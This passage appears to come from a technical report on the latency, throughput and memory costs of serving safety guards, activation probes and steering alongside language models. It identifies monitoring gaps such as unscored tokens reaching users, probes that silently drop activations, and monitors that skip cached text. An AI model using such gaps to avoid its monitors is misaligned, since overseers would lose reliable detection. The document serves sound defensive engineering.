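Holding back a reply until a guard has checked it can delay the user by far more than the guard's running time. In the earlier worked example, an 8B model serves 64 users on an H100, and a 1B guard needs about 5 milliseconds to read a finished conversation. Without the guard, the server could show the first token after about 32 milliseconds of prefill, not counting the queue. If it waits for the guard to read the finished reply, the user sees nothing for about 2.3 seconds. Streaming the reply avoids this delay, but the user may read harmful text before the guard flags it.

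When a guard runs before generation, the main model does no work on blocked prompts. Running the guard alongside the main model lets generation start sooner, but the model then does some work on prompts that the guard blocks. This wasted work is small on ordinary traffic, because the guard blocks few prompts.

Checking a reply in chunks limits how much unchecked text can reach the user. *SentGuard* (2026) estimates the delay for a 4B guard that takes 36 milliseconds per call. The average reply has 160 tokens in 16 chunks of about one sentence each. One check at the end adds 36 milliseconds, whereas pausing the main model for a check after every chunk adds 16 × 36, or 576 milliseconds.

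If the main model keeps writing, each check overlaps with the next chunk. For n chunks of c tokens, a main model that writes v tokens per second and a guard that takes g seconds per call, the delay to the end of the reply is roughly

added delay = g + (n − 1) × max(0, g − c/v)

At 160 tokens per second, the main model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write a chunk, so only the last check delays the user. At 320 tokens per second, the guard is slightly slower than the main model, and the formula gives 107 milliseconds. SentGuard's simulated replays of test responses gave 102.5 milliseconds.

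The simulation assumes the guard has no queue. If queueing doubled the guard's response time to 72 milliseconds, the delay added to the end of the reply at 160 tokens per second would rise from 36 to about 215 milliseconds. The guard also delays the start of the reply, which the end-of-reply measurement doesn't show. At 80 tokens per second, the user waits for nine more tokens and one check before seeing any text, which adds about 150 milliseconds.

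Overlap doesn't reduce the guard's work. The guard makes 16 calls per reply with or without it, which take 576 milliseconds in total if it handles them one at a time. Stopping unsafe replies early does save some of the main model's time. SentGuard saved 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe reply across five test sets. A test with mostly harmful prompts would exaggerate the overall saving, because safe replies run to their full length.

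### Rechecking a growing reply

Suppose a guard checks a reply of N tokens every k tokens, so it makes m = N/k checks, and needs the prompt of P tokens as context each time. If it starts from the beginning at every check, the total number of tokens it processes is

mP + N(m + 1)/2

If it keeps its KV cache between checks, it processes each token once, or P + N tokens in total, however often it checks.

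The table applies this to the 1B guard from the worked example, with a 1,000-token prompt, a 300-token reply and the same assumptions as before. The main model uses 68 milliseconds of GPU time per request at a batch size of 64.

| Tokens between checks | Tokens processed without reuse | Guard time without reuse (ms) | With reuse, one user at a time (ms) | With reuse, 64 users together (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
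| 300 | 1,300 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 3,600 | 15 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 30 | 11,650 | 47 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 34,650 | 140 | 22 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 345,150 | 1,396 | 183 | 6.8 |

If the guard doesn't reuse its earlier computation, checking every 10 tokens takes twice as much GPU time as running the main model. Most of that time goes to the prompt, which the guard processes 30 times. Reuse avoids this repetition, but the guard must still read its weights at every check, so frequent checks are practical only if it handles many users together. *Trust The Typical* (2026) builds its guard into vLLM's output loop to do this. It accumulates new text, checks several requests together and schedules the checks to balance their frequency against the computing they need.

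An ordinary guard on vLLM can get most of this reuse from prefix caching if the new text comes at the end of the guard's prompt. Some guards add an instruction after the conversation asking for a verdict, which the server has to process again at every check. With a check every 10 tokens, a 100-token instruction adds 3,000 tokens of work over a 300-token reply, more than twice the length of the conversation. On a busy guard server, other requests may also push the stored text out of the cache between checks, so the tester should record the cache hit rate under load.

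Computing fewer scores doesn't help much for a separate guard with a small classification layer, because the guard still has to read every token and reading is nearly all of its work. It is worthwhile for *PGuard* (2026), which works on the main model's own activations, so scoring is a large part of its work. PGuard updates its stored state at each token but computes a score only every *p* tokens, which skips about 1 − 1/*p* of the scoring runs.

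### Can a streaming guard keep up?

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a 0.8B guard that scores each token as the main model writes it and keeps its state between tokens. On an otherwise idle H100, scoring one token took 22.2 milliseconds for a single reply. Scoring one token from each of 64 replies together took 23.7 milliseconds, or 2,705 tokens per second in total. These times hardly changed between 128 and 1,024 tokens into the reply, because 18 of the guard's 24 layers store a state of fixed size instead of a growing KV cache.

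Lenin and colleagues summarise the result as 0.37 milliseconds per token per stream, which is each reply's share of the GPU's time (23.7 milliseconds divided by 64). Each reply still gets a new score only every 23.7 milliseconds. In the worked example, the main model writes a token for each user every 7.66 milliseconds, so it would write three tokens in the time the guard takes to score one.

More guard GPUs wouldn't solve this, since a step takes 22.2 milliseconds even for one reply. The delay comes mostly from kernel launches. Reading the weights of a 0.8B model takes only about half a millisecond on an H100, and Lenin and colleagues did not use CUDA graphs. An operator could shorten each step with CUDA graphs, or run fewer steps by giving the guard several tokens of each reply at once. Four tokens take 31 milliseconds to generate, so the guard would keep up if a step with four tokens per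 reply still took about 24 milliseconds.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) compares the two speeds directly, with the ratio

ρ = guard's time per token / main model's time per token

If ρ is below 1, a verdict arrives before the next token reaches the user. Otherwise, about ⌈ρ⌉ − 1 more tokens reach the user before the server can stop the reply. On an H100, seven guards with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per token, while the main model, Llama 3 8B, took 9.8. ρ was below 1 for all seven, but only narrowly for the 8B guard, at 0.97.

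That ratio also indicates how much hardware the guard needs. An 8B guard that takes 97% as long per token as the main model needs nearly as much GPU time, so running it on its own GPU roughly doubles the hardware but adds almost no delay. These tests ran one reply at a time. In production, the ratio depends on the batch size and load of both servers.

The ratio also depends on how well the tester has tuned the main model. With Llama 3 70B, the 8B guard's ratio was only 0.096, but the main model took 99 milliseconds per token on two H100s. At full memory bandwidth, two GPUs working in parallel could read its weights in about 21 milliseconds, and reading the guard's weights would take 4.8 milliseconds. If both models ran at those speeds, the ratio would be about 0.23.

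### One-label guards under load

Published latency distributions exist for three guards that read their input in one pass, but the tests are not directly comparable. GLiGuard, from Minko and colleagues, is a 147-million-parameter encoder, which classifies text without generating any. Persona Guardrail, Uber's guard, uses the 30B model mentioned above. The Protect figures are for two output tokens. Latencies are in milliseconds.

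| Guard | Source | Hardware and batching | Load | Median | 90th or 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | Minko and colleagues | One A100, batches of up to 64, 50 ms limit on waiting for a batch | 193.6 requests per second | 480 | 750 (95th) | 900 |
| Persona Guardrail | Pal and colleagues | One accelerator, vLLM, inputs of up to 4,096 tokens | 5 to 50 requests per second | 19–25 | 57–61 (90th) | 77–104 |
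| Protect | Avinash and colleagues | One H100, vLLM | Not stated | 26 | 49 (90th) | 70 |

GLiGuard's median latency looks long for such a small model because it was measured with dynamic batching, in which the server collects waiting requests and runs them together. At batch size one, the model took only 20 milliseconds per request and handled 51 requests per second. Dynamic batching raised throughput almost fourfold but made the median latency 24 times as long. Some of the extra throughput may come from TensorRT, the software used for the best result, because plain PyTorch reached only 148 requests per second with the same batching.

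The 50-millisecond limit on waiting for a batch accounts for only about a tenth of the median latency. Most of the delay probably comes from running at full load. At 193.6 requests per second, a batch of 64 takes about 330 milliseconds. A request that arrives halfway through one batch and joins the next would take about 500 milliseconds, close to the measured median.

On a nearly idle server, by contrast, the waiting limit matters most. A lone request could wait the full 50 milliseconds for others to arrive and then take another 20 to run. Shortening the limit would speed up such requests but hardly change the figures at full load.

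The rate of 193.6 requests per second is therefore the guard's maximum throughput, not the rate it can sustain under a strict latency limit. If a guard takes 900 milliseconds at the 99th percentile and has to finish before generation starts, it would exceed MLPerf's half-second limit on time to first token (TTFT) for interactive use of Llama 3.1 8B. The operator would have to run it at a lower request rate, and the published figures don't show how much lower.

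Pal and colleagues tested a range of request rates, so their results are more useful for estimating capacity. Their latency target was 100 milliseconds at the 90th percentile, which the guard met easily even at 50 requests per second. The 99th percentile reached 100 milliseconds at 30 requests per second, so applying the target to that percentile would reduce the guard's capacity from at least 50 requests per second to about 30. The accelerator was less than 65% busy throughout, so average utilisation is a poor indicator of how long the slowest requests take.

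Uber's guard also benefits from prefix caching. Its instructions and policy text are the same for every request and make up about 93% of the input tokens, so the server has to process only about 70 new tokens of a 1,000-token input. With so few tokens, memory traffic and fixed delays limit speed more than arithmetic does, and batching the guard's requests becomes useful again. Testing with the cache off would greatly overstate the work, and repeating identical user messages would understate it.

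The reported latency covers one call to the model and excludes network and application time. Uber's guard checks both the request and the reply, and the agent waits for each check, so a user waits for two calls per turn. In the comparison of candidates, the same model's median was 95 milliseconds. Pal and colleagues attribute a reduction of about 30% to their new serving design, which leaves most of the difference between 95 and 19–25 milliseconds unexplained.

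The Protect figures give the range of latencies but not how it changes with load. WildGuard and the 12B LlamaGuard-4 had medians of 22 and 28 milliseconds in the same test, so having three times Protect's effective 4 billion parameters made little difference to latency. Avinash and colleagues attribute the differences between the guards mainly to the length of their prompt templates. Protect uses a separately trained adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each of its four safety categories. Checking one text for all four would take four passes, unless the operator combined the adapters.

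### Long inputs

Guards often have a much shorter input limit than the models they protect. Minko and colleagues trained GLiGuard on texts of at most 384 tokens. Checking a 1,300-token conversation in pieces of that length would take four requests, so 193.6 requests per second would cover about 48 conversations per second. The guard might also miss harmful content that spans two pieces, and overlapping the pieces to prevent this would add work.

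A limit on input length can improve the reported latency by removing the slowest requests. In Uber's production traffic, 2.1% of guard inputs exceed 4,096 tokens, and the server rejects them before they reach the GPU. The reported 99th percentile therefore covers only the shorter inputs. If the server processed the longer ones, they would probably include the slowest 1% of all requests. Testers should state how many requests the limit excludes and what happens to them, since an operator with long agent sessions might have to reject most of its traffic.

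HaloGuard was trained on texts of at most 2,048 tokens. For longer replies, it scores one window at the start and one at the end, which together cover about twice that length. As a reply grows, the second window moves with it, so the guard cannot simply continue from its stored state. The nearly constant step time that Lenin and colleagues measured up to 1,024 tokens may therefore not hold for these longer replies.

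### No added delay, but a second GPU

Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, provide an unusually clear example of hardware that a latency measurement misses. They run models under homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on a user's data without decrypting it. Their main model is Llama 3 8B, and one of their guards is Llama Guard 3, another 8B model. They define a guard's overhead as

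Δτ = response time with the guard − response time without it

Min and colleagues measured zero latency overhead for every guard they tested. The main model ran on one H200 and the guard on another, and the guard always finished before the main model had written its 200 tokens. Llama Guard used about 140 gibibytes of memory on the second GPU. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the guards use memory and computation, but their definition of latency overhead doesn't include either.

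They also describe a way to run both models on one GPU by packing their data together. This needs no extra memory for encrypted data, but the batch holds 8 guarded requests instead of 16 unguarded ones. The two-GPU arrangement handles 16 guarded requests, which is also 8 per GPU. The guard therefore halves the requests per GPU in both cases, unless the operator gives the second GPU more work after the guard has finished.

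The choice of metric also affects which guards seem best. Min and colleagues left out guards that read the finished reply because they add directly to response time. Such a guard might still need less hardware than one that runs alongside the main model.

In ordinary serving, a guard on its own GPU may also leave most of that GPU idle. The 1B guard in the worked example could read about 190 finished conversations per second on an H100, while each main-model GPU completes about 15. Even if the guard ran at only 65% of its maximum rate, to leave room for queueing, it could serve eight main-model GPUs.

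### Sharing memory and time on one GPU

A guard that shares the main model's GPU needs no extra hardware until the server runs short of memory or time. Suppose vLLM can use 72 gigabytes of an 80-gigabyte H100. An 8B model leaves 56 gigabytes, enough for the KV caches of about 329 conversations of 1,300 tokens each. The table shows how different guards would reduce the number of conversations, assuming that each 8B guard has the same architecture as the main model.

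| Guard on the same GPU | Conversations that fit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 329 | |
| 1B, reading each finished reply | 317 | 4% |
| 8B, reading each finished reply | 235 | 29% |
| 8B, keeping a KV cache for every open reply | 117 | 64% |

Keeping the guard's KV cache avoids repeated arithmetic, as the rechecking example showed, but here it doubles the cache each conversation needs. An operator running only 64 conversations at a time would not notice the loss, but one who relies on batches of 256 would need smaller batches with either 8B guard.

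A shared guard can also interrupt the main model. If the two cannot run at the same time, a 1B guard that reads a finished conversation stops decode for about 5 milliseconds, and an 8B guard stops it for about 42. With the larger guard, the gap between two tokens would rise from 8 to 50 milliseconds for all 64 users. About 64 other conversations finish during one reply, so each user would see about 64 of these pauses. Time per output token (TPOT) averages these pauses with the normal gaps, so the tester should also report the 99th percentile of the individual gaps.

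## Measuring monitors that read the model's activations

A probe needs so little arithmetic that developers often describe the added computation as negligible. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes add "virtually no additional computational cost". According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, running the probe is the only extra computation. This makes probes a natural first stage of monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as layer 0 of the company's internal monitoring, below a model-based reviewer and two further automated stages.

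At every step, besides computing the score, a busy server has to find each user's activations, get them to the probe and perhaps hold back text until a score arrives.

### Matching rows to users

With continuous batching, the layout of the table of activations changes at every step. Undercurrent, Khatri's monitoring software, works out the layout from the scheduler's records, which show how many tokens of each request the model is processing in the current step and how many it has already processed. Undercurrent goes through the requests in order, assigns each one as many rows as it has tokens in this step, and numbers their positions from where the request left off. Any position past the end of the prompt belongs to the reply.

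Suppose request A is in decode with 900 tokens processed. The model has processed 1,024 tokens of request B's long prompt and is now processing the next 512. Request C is in decode with 2,300 tokens processed. With rows and positions both counted from zero, row 0 is A's position 900, rows 1 to 512 are B's positions 1,024 to 1,535, and row 513 is C's position 2,300. If A finishes and the next step processes another 512 of B's tokens, C moves to row 512.

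Undercurrent computes this map once per step and reuses it for every monitored layer. The mapping code is plain Python that handles one row at a time, so prompts take more CPU time than decode. At an assumed one microsecond per row, 64 decode rows would take 0.06 milliseconds and an 8,192-token piece of a prompt would take 8 milliseconds.

A mistake in the map would assign one user's score to another without slowing the server, so a load test has to check scores as well as speed. The simplest check is to run some prompts alone, run them again in a mixed batch, and compare the scores. The tester should also load the server until it evicts requests, because the server then recomputes their earlier tokens, and a probe that keeps a memory of the conversation could count those tokens twice.

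Khatri describes another error that a timing test would miss. In Llama-type models, vLLM postpones one addition until the next layer, so a simple hook reads only part of the activations the probe was trained on. Undercurrent does the addition itself. Its release test compares the result token by token with activations from Hugging Face's Transformers library and allows a relative error of 0.1%.

### Holding text and stopping a request

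The user's delay depends on what the server does while it waits for a score.

| What waits for the score | Delay for the monitored user | Delay for other users | Unscored text the user may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None, unless the probe competes for the GPU | Everything written before the verdict |
| Delivery of the text | The time to score each token | None, unless the probe competes for the GPU | None |
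| The next decode step | The probe's time at every monitored token | The same | At least one token on vLLM |

Holding back text until the probe has scored it is called score gating. The GPU keeps generating while the probe runs, so the scoring times don't accumulate over the reply as long as the probe keeps up. However, a token has no activations until the model processes it as input in the following step. If the gate requires a score that includes that token, the text arrives at least one decode step late. One step takes about 8 milliseconds in the earlier worked example, where an 8B model serves 64 users on an H100.

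A probe that blocks the next step is much riskier. vLLM runs the whole batch in one forward pass, so when a hook waits for one user's probe, nobody's next token can start. Undercurrent lets the operator set a time limit, which is 250 milliseconds in Khatri's sample configuration. On the 64-user server, a single probe that used the full limit would delay every user by about 33 normal steps.

After five timeouts or errors in a row, Undercurrent switches the probe to its default mode. In that mode, according to Khatri, the server waits until the probe finishes, which would remove the time limit just when the probe is slowest. A load test of any blocking probe should include some deliberately slow calls.

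Stopping a request takes time too. vLLM schedules a complete step before it checks for cancelled requests, so Khatri expects at least one extra token after an alarm and a few more under heavy load. If vLLM's engine runs in a separate process, Undercurrent has to poll it for activations, which can add another step. A gate keeps these extra tokens from reaching the user. If there is no gate, the tester should record how many get through at each load.

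### What Undercurrent's own test can show

Khatri measured Undercurrent's overhead with GPT-2, a model of 124 million parameters, on a laptop CPU. Each run generated 64 tokens for each of 16 prompts, one prompt at a time, and Khatri repeated every configuration three times. Without probes, the model generated 21.3 tokens per second, with a standard deviation of 1.1 between repeats. Every configuration with normal probes came within 7% of that speed, and several were slightly faster. Khatri concludes only that the overhead is too small to distinguish from noise in this test, and makes no claim about GPUs.

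The direct timings are more useful. A very simple probe took about 24 microseconds per activation, and a small neural network took about 160 microseconds. Eight of the small networks added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of GPT-2's 47-millisecond step.

That percentage would be very different on a GPU server. If a CPU scored 64 users' tokens one after another at 160 microseconds each, the probe would add 10 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 7.66 milliseconds. Even the 24-microsecond probe would add 20%. A server CPU is faster than a laptop's, but an 8B model's activations are more than five times as wide as GPT-2's. A probe that blocks generation should therefore score all users' tokens in one batch, preferably on the GPU.

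Reading activations less often also reduces the overhead. Khatri trained a toxicity probe that reads only the last token of the prompt, so it runs once per request. The 8B server completes about 15 requests per second. If each run stopped the batch for 160 microseconds, the server would lose 0.24% of its time. Such a probe can reject a bad prompt before the reply begins, but it doesn't check the reply.

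A report that a background probe adds no overhead means little without the share of tokens it scored, because the probe may have skipped some of them. Khatri slowed a background probe to 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as a decode step, and limited its queue to four entries. When Undercurrent could discard activations when the queue was full, generation continued at about its normal speed, but the probe scored only about half of the 1,008 activations in each repeat. When Undercurrent had to keep every activation, throughput fell by 53%.

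### The Iris Cyber Probe under load

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI tested a probe in conditions much closer to production. Their Iris Cyber Probe looks for cyber misuse in Beam-501B-A23B, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for each token. For every token of the prompt and the reply, the probe reads the 5,120 activations that enter one layer, compresses them to 64 features, updates a memory of 128 numbers and turns the result into a score.

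The probe's compression step takes 2 × 5,120 × 64 = 655,360 operations per token. Updating the memory takes another 32,768 and computing the final score takes 256, for a total of 688,384. Beam uses about 46 billion operations per token, so the probe adds roughly 0.0015%.

For the load test, Alfano and colleagues ran Beam in SGLang on four B300 GPUs and sent it coding sessions from the AgentX benchmark. They turned on prefix caching, speculative decoding and CUDA graphs for decode, so the baseline was fast. They compared the server without a probe, with the probe on one of the four GPUs, and with the probe on a fifth GPU. In both probe set-ups, the clients held back each token until its score arrived.

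The experiment covered seven loads, from 1 to 64 simulated users, with two 20-minute runs per setting. One sweep went from the lightest load to the heaviest and the other went back down, so a steady drift would affect all loads about equally.

On the shared GPU at 64 users, output throughput fell by 4.8% and the median time to first token (TTFT) rose by a third, from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The fifth GPU, which increased the GPU count by a quarter, reduced the throughput loss to 0.6% but helped less with latency. The median time to the end of a reply was 3.16 seconds without the probe, 3.72 with the shared GPU and 3.50 with the extra one.

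The 4.8% loss is about 3,200 times the probe's share of the arithmetic. Alfano and colleagues don't separate the causes, but the candidates are copying activations, running the probe's small GPU programs, and scheduling delays. They estimate that about 0.8 percentage points of the loss are an artifact of the measurement window, which was about 1,240 seconds for the shared set-up instead of 1,230, probably because two requests ran until the cut-off. That leaves a loss of roughly 4%.

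The shared set-up's loss may have been larger with fewer users than at the heaviest load, where it was 4.8%. The set-up stayed within 8% of the baseline across all seven loads, so the loss at a lighter load could have exceeded 4.8%. That would fit a delay that is mostly fixed per step.

The 0.6% loss is smaller than the 1.4% drift in the control runs, so it may be noise. If repeated runs vary by 1%, detecting a 0.6% loss reliably would take about 45 runs of each kind instead of two. A loss of 4% to 5% is probably real. However, each set-up may have had its own machines, because the test ran six copies of the server on 26 GPUs, exactly enough for two copies of each set-up (2 × (4 + 4 + 5)). If so, small differences between the machines are mixed in with the probe's effect.

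Replies took 11% longer with the fifth GPU, but throughput hardly changed. AgentX sessions include pauses and some very long requests, so an extra third of a second on a typical request probably has little effect on how many tokens a session produces in 20 minutes. The test was a closed loop, so it may understate the increase in latency.

Score gating can also lower the measured time per output token (TPOT) even when it delays every token. In an invented example, the first of 301 tokens normally arrives after 300 milliseconds and the last after 3,300, so TPOT is 10 milliseconds. If a gate delays the first token by 100 milliseconds and the last by 40, TPOT drops to 9.8 milliseconds. Alfano and colleagues warn of this effect, so a test of a gated probe also needs to measure time to first token (TTFT) and total time.

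The text in AgentX is synthetic, so the load test measures the overhead of computing scores but not of acting on them. In a separate replay of 1,282 successful attacks, the probe flagged 1,171 before the answer began and 24 during it. Stopping at those points would save the server most of the work on each attack.

### Probe designs

Alfano and colleagues also trained other kinds of probe on the same data. The table uses their operation counts for a conversation of 19,200 tokens, about the median length in their test set. The memory column is calculated from the sizes they give. The detection score measures how well a probe finds harmful passages at false-positive rates up to 10%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

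| Probe | Operations per token | Memory per conversation | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, each token alone | 1.31 million | None | 0.835 |
| Fixed-query attention | 0.66 million | 2 numbers | 0.786 |
| Iris (recurrent) | 0.69 million | 128 numbers | 0.884 |
| Mamba-2 (recurrent) | 0.76 million | About 9,000 numbers | 0.878 |
| Full attention | 10.7 million | 9.8 million numbers | 0.871 |

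Compressing the activations accounts for most of the arithmetic in all of these except full attention. The small network needs twice as many operations as Iris only because its best version kept 128 features instead of 64. A linear probe on one layer skips the compression and needs just 10,240 operations per token.

Fixed-query attention uses the same learned query for every token and keeps a running weighted average, so its work per token stays constant. Full attention compares every token with all earlier ones, which averages about 103 million operations per token in a conversation of 200,000 tokens. That is only 0.2% of Beam's arithmetic, but the probe would need a cache of about 205 megabytes for that one conversation, so memory becomes a problem for this family of probes long before arithmetic does.

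Alfano and colleagues summarise reports from two other companies on probes for production use. OpenAI's, from November 2026, describes a small neural network followed by fixed-query attention with decay. Goodfire's, from October 2026, covers cyber monitors for the open model Kimi K3. Goodfire integrated the monitors into a serving program but hasn't released the integration, so outsiders can't run it on their own traffic.

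*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is much more complex than any probe in the table. For each token of the reply, a small router uses the prompt and the reply so far to select a few layers to read. One recurrent network then combines the activations from those layers, and another tracks the risk from token to token. The router also keeps its own KV cache.

The whole guard has 15.6 million trainable parameters and takes about 2.3 milliseconds per token. An H100 could read that many weights in about 9 microseconds, so nearly all of the time must come from launching small programs and running steps in sequence. If the server had to wait for the guard, a 7-millisecond decode step would take about a third longer and a 20-millisecond step more than a tenth longer. Recording the guard's work in a CUDA graph might make it considerably faster.

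Batching also makes ADTGuard harder to serve. Different users' tokens need different layers at the same step, so the server must either select rows separately at each layer or copy every layer's activations for every user. Before the reply starts, the guard also averages the prompt's activations over all layers, so even a short reply requires reading them from every layer.

### Retrained final layers

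A developer can also retrain a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier. In their study of representation re-use, Cunningham and colleagues found that this classifier outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the main model's size, while linear probes only matched a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size.

The server has to run both versions of the layer, because the main model still uses the original to generate its reply. Retraining also changes the keys and values that the layer computes, so the retrained copy needs its own KV cache. In Llama-3.1-8B, one layer has about 218 million parameters. Reading the copy's weights takes 0.13 milliseconds per step on an H100, and reading its cache for the 64 users in the worked example takes another 0.09 milliseconds. Together, these reads make each step 2.9% longer.

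With a single user, the same calculation gives 2.7%. The extra layer does the same mix of work as the other 32 layers, so its share stays near 3% at any load. This is one of the few safety checks for which a single-stream test should give roughly the right percentage. The copy's weights and cache also reduce the number of 1,300-token conversations that fit on the GPU from 329 to about 316.

A separate guard model a quarter of the main model's size would have 2 billion parameters. If it read each finished conversation once, it would add about 15% to GPU time at 64 users, on the worked example's assumptions. The retrained layer would take about a fifth of that added time and score every token as it appears, as long as the server can give it the activations and still use CUDA graphs.

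### Tokens from the prefix cache

The model produces no activations for tokens in the prefix cache. A probe that scores each token separately can continue with the new tokens if the serving system saved the probe's result for the cached ones. A recurrent probe also needs its internal state from the exact point where the cached text ends.

The server can save that memory alongside the KV cache. A token's activations depend only on the token itself and the text before it, so the saved state is valid for any later request that begins with the same text, even one from another user. In the Iris test, each page of the KV cache held 64 tokens. Saving a copy of the probe's memory with each page would take 512 bytes per page in a four-byte format, or about 154 kilobytes for a 19,200-token conversation. The KV cache of Llama-3.1-8B takes 8.4 megabytes for 64 tokens.

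Saved states become useless when the developer installs a new version of the probe. Saving the activations themselves avoids this problem but takes far more room. Saving one layer's activations in Llama-3.1-8B would add 6% to the size of the KV cache.

The other option is to recompute the cached part of the prompt by running it through the model again. ProbeX's developer found that this cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2. The slowdown depends on how much of the traffic comes from the cache. In the worked example with 900 of 1,000 prompt tokens cached, recomputing them would raise the GPU time per request from 39 to 68 milliseconds, a factor of 1.7. In agent sessions with a 99% hit rate, the server would process a hundred times as many prompt tokens. The server could save some work by stopping at the layer the probe reads, since the later layers' keys and values are already in the cache.

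Some monitors might skip the cached tokens. They would perform well in a load test, but a recurrent probe that did this would start each turn with no memory of the conversation. Comparing scores with the cache on and off would reveal the problem. Alfano and colleagues kept prefix caching on throughout and got valid scores for every completed request, so a probe with memory can work with the cache. Their results don't show how much of the 4.8% loss came from managing the probe's state.

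### Speculative decoding and multiple GPUs

With speculative decoding, a probe receives activations for proposed tokens that the large model may reject. In the Iris test, the draft model proposed eight tokens at a time. If the large model accepts three of them, it has processed nine rows for that user (the last confirmed token and the eight proposals), but only four belong to the actual text. A probe that scores all nine rows does 2.25 times as much work as necessary.

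For a recurrent probe, wasted work on rejected tokens matters less than keeping those tokens out of its memory. The probe can wait until the server has accepted or rejected the tokens, or it can score all of them, save its memory after each one, and restore the copy saved after the last accepted token. Waiting is simpler but delays the scores slightly. In either case, a test without speculative decoding would not measure the extra rows or the bookkeeping.

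When a large model is served with tensor parallelism, several GPUs each hold part of every layer and exchange partial results before the next layer starts. Each GPU then has a full copy of the activations that most probes read, so one copy is enough. Undercurrent removes the duplicates, though Khatri has validated its vLLM version only with a single worker.

Because the GPUs have to wait for one another, a probe on one of them can slow down all four. If it delays its GPU by half a millisecond per step, the server loses two milliseconds of GPU time. This may explain part of the Iris probe's loss on the shared GPU. Dividing the rows among the four GPUs would help with long prompts, where there is enough work to divide, but would help little in decode, where the minimum launch time makes up most of the delay.

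### Whether probes are effectively free

The claim is right by a wide margin if it is only about the number of arithmetic operations. The average conversation in Alfano and colleagues' test set has about 41,000 tokens. The Iris probe uses 28 billion operations to score all of it, fewer than Beam needs for a single token.

On servers, the claim is true only for some ways of attaching a probe. ProbeX's overhead of about 0% didn't include scoring. The Iris figures cover the whole process, so its 4.8% loss is a better estimate of what an operator should expect from a gated probe on a shared GPU, at least until someone repeats the test on other models.

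The probe's advantage over a small guard model also shrinks when overhead is measured in server time. By operation count, the 1B guard in the worked example adds 12.5% and the Iris probe adds 0.0015%, a difference of several thousand times. In GPU time at 64 users, the guard adds an estimated 7.7% and the probe a measured 4.8%. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different models and hardware, and the guard's estimate leaves out launches and queueing. The probe also scores every token, while the guard reads only finished replies.

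A developer who wants to know where a probe's overhead comes from can add its parts one at a time:

| Run | Added to the previous run | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (the production server) | |
| 2 | Copying the activations | Copies and any lost optimisations |
| 3 | Scoring in the background | Competition for the GPU and CPU |
| 4 | Holding text until its score arrives | Delay in delivery |
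| 5 | Stopping flagged requests, on realistic text | Work saved, and tokens generated after an alarm |

From run 3 onwards, the tester should confirm that the probe has scored every token. If run 2 already shows most of the loss, a smaller probe won't help, and the developer should change how the server copies the activations.

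## Measuring activation steering

Steering attaches inside the forward pass, as a probe does, but it can't run in the background. The next layer needs the changed activations, so any time steering takes delays the whole batch. The usual form adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations h that leave a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Developers often obtain v by averaging the model's activations over examples of the behaviour they want and subtracting the average over examples without it.

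### Arithmetic and memory traffic

If the developer multiplies v by α in advance, steering takes one addition per activation. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that this is 0.000032% of Llama 2 7B's arithmetic when steering one layer. If a written instruction does the steering instead, 100 tokens of instruction before a 20-token question account for 84% of the prefill arithmetic, although a server with prefix caching would skip most of that work.

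Memory traffic is a better guide to how long steering takes. A separate steering kernel reads each row of activations (8 kilobytes in Llama-3.1-8B), writes it back, and reads the steering vector v once for the whole batch. With 64 requests in decode, that is about 1.06 megabytes per layer, which an H100 can move in 0.3 microseconds. Launching the kernel takes longer, about 1.3 microseconds inside a CUDA graph.

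Fusing the addition into an existing kernel avoids a separate launch. For example, the kernel that adds a layer's output to its input already has the activations loaded, so it only needs to read 8 more kilobytes for v. The extra time is then too short for any load test to detect. But steering in the middle of a fused kernel adds a launch, because the developer has to split that kernel in two.

### Steering only some requests

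A server may need to steer some users' requests and leave others alone. If all the steered requests use the same vector, the kernel can multiply αv by a mask, which is 1 for their rows and 0 for the rest. If requests use different vectors, the server stores the vectors in a table V and gives each row r an index i and a strength:

h′(r) = h(r) + α(r) × V[i(r)]

Entry 0 of the table can hold zeros for unsteered requests. Reading a separate vector for each of 64 rows raises the traffic to about 1.6 megabytes per layer, which takes 0.5 microseconds. Storing 100 vectors for each of the 32 layers takes 26 megabytes, so neither time nor memory is a serious obstacle.

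This design also works with CUDA graphs because the table and the list of indices stay at fixed addresses, and the server overwrites the list before each step. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a system for vLLM that uses a mask with one bit for each request-application pair. An operator can also disable an application's kernels in the recorded graph between steps, so unused steering takes no time. Restarting vLLM to remove it would take 28 seconds for an 8B model.

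Version 1 of vLLM Hook, IBM's plug-in, also builds steering into the CUDA graphs by default. A configuration file sets the method, strength, layers and vector, and each request can override them. Ko and colleagues call the decoding overhead small but give no figure. In ICML's *vLLM Hook*, a set of slides on the plug-in, one example took 2.67 seconds on vLLM without steering and 2.71 seconds with it, but a 1.5% difference is too small to establish from one example. Steering the same model in Hugging Face's Transformers library took 25.1 seconds.

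vLLM-Lens handles mixed batches with Python hooks. It looks up where each request's rows begin and adds the vector only to the rows of the request that asked for it. When several GPUs share each layer, it repeats the addition on all of them, because each continues with its own copy of the activations. Its developers' figure of about 20% is for extracting activations, and they have not published a throughput figure for steering.

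### Throughput with full batches

Blum and colleagues provide the best batched measurements of steering so far. They tested nine applications, seven of which steer, on models of 8 to 123 billion parameters running on A100s. Each run sent 250 chat prompts to vLLM at once, with 512 input and 128 output tokens per request, and the baseline used CUDA graphs. Throughput fell by 1.84% on average. Steering every layer was slowest, and running six applications together reduced throughput by 9.7%.

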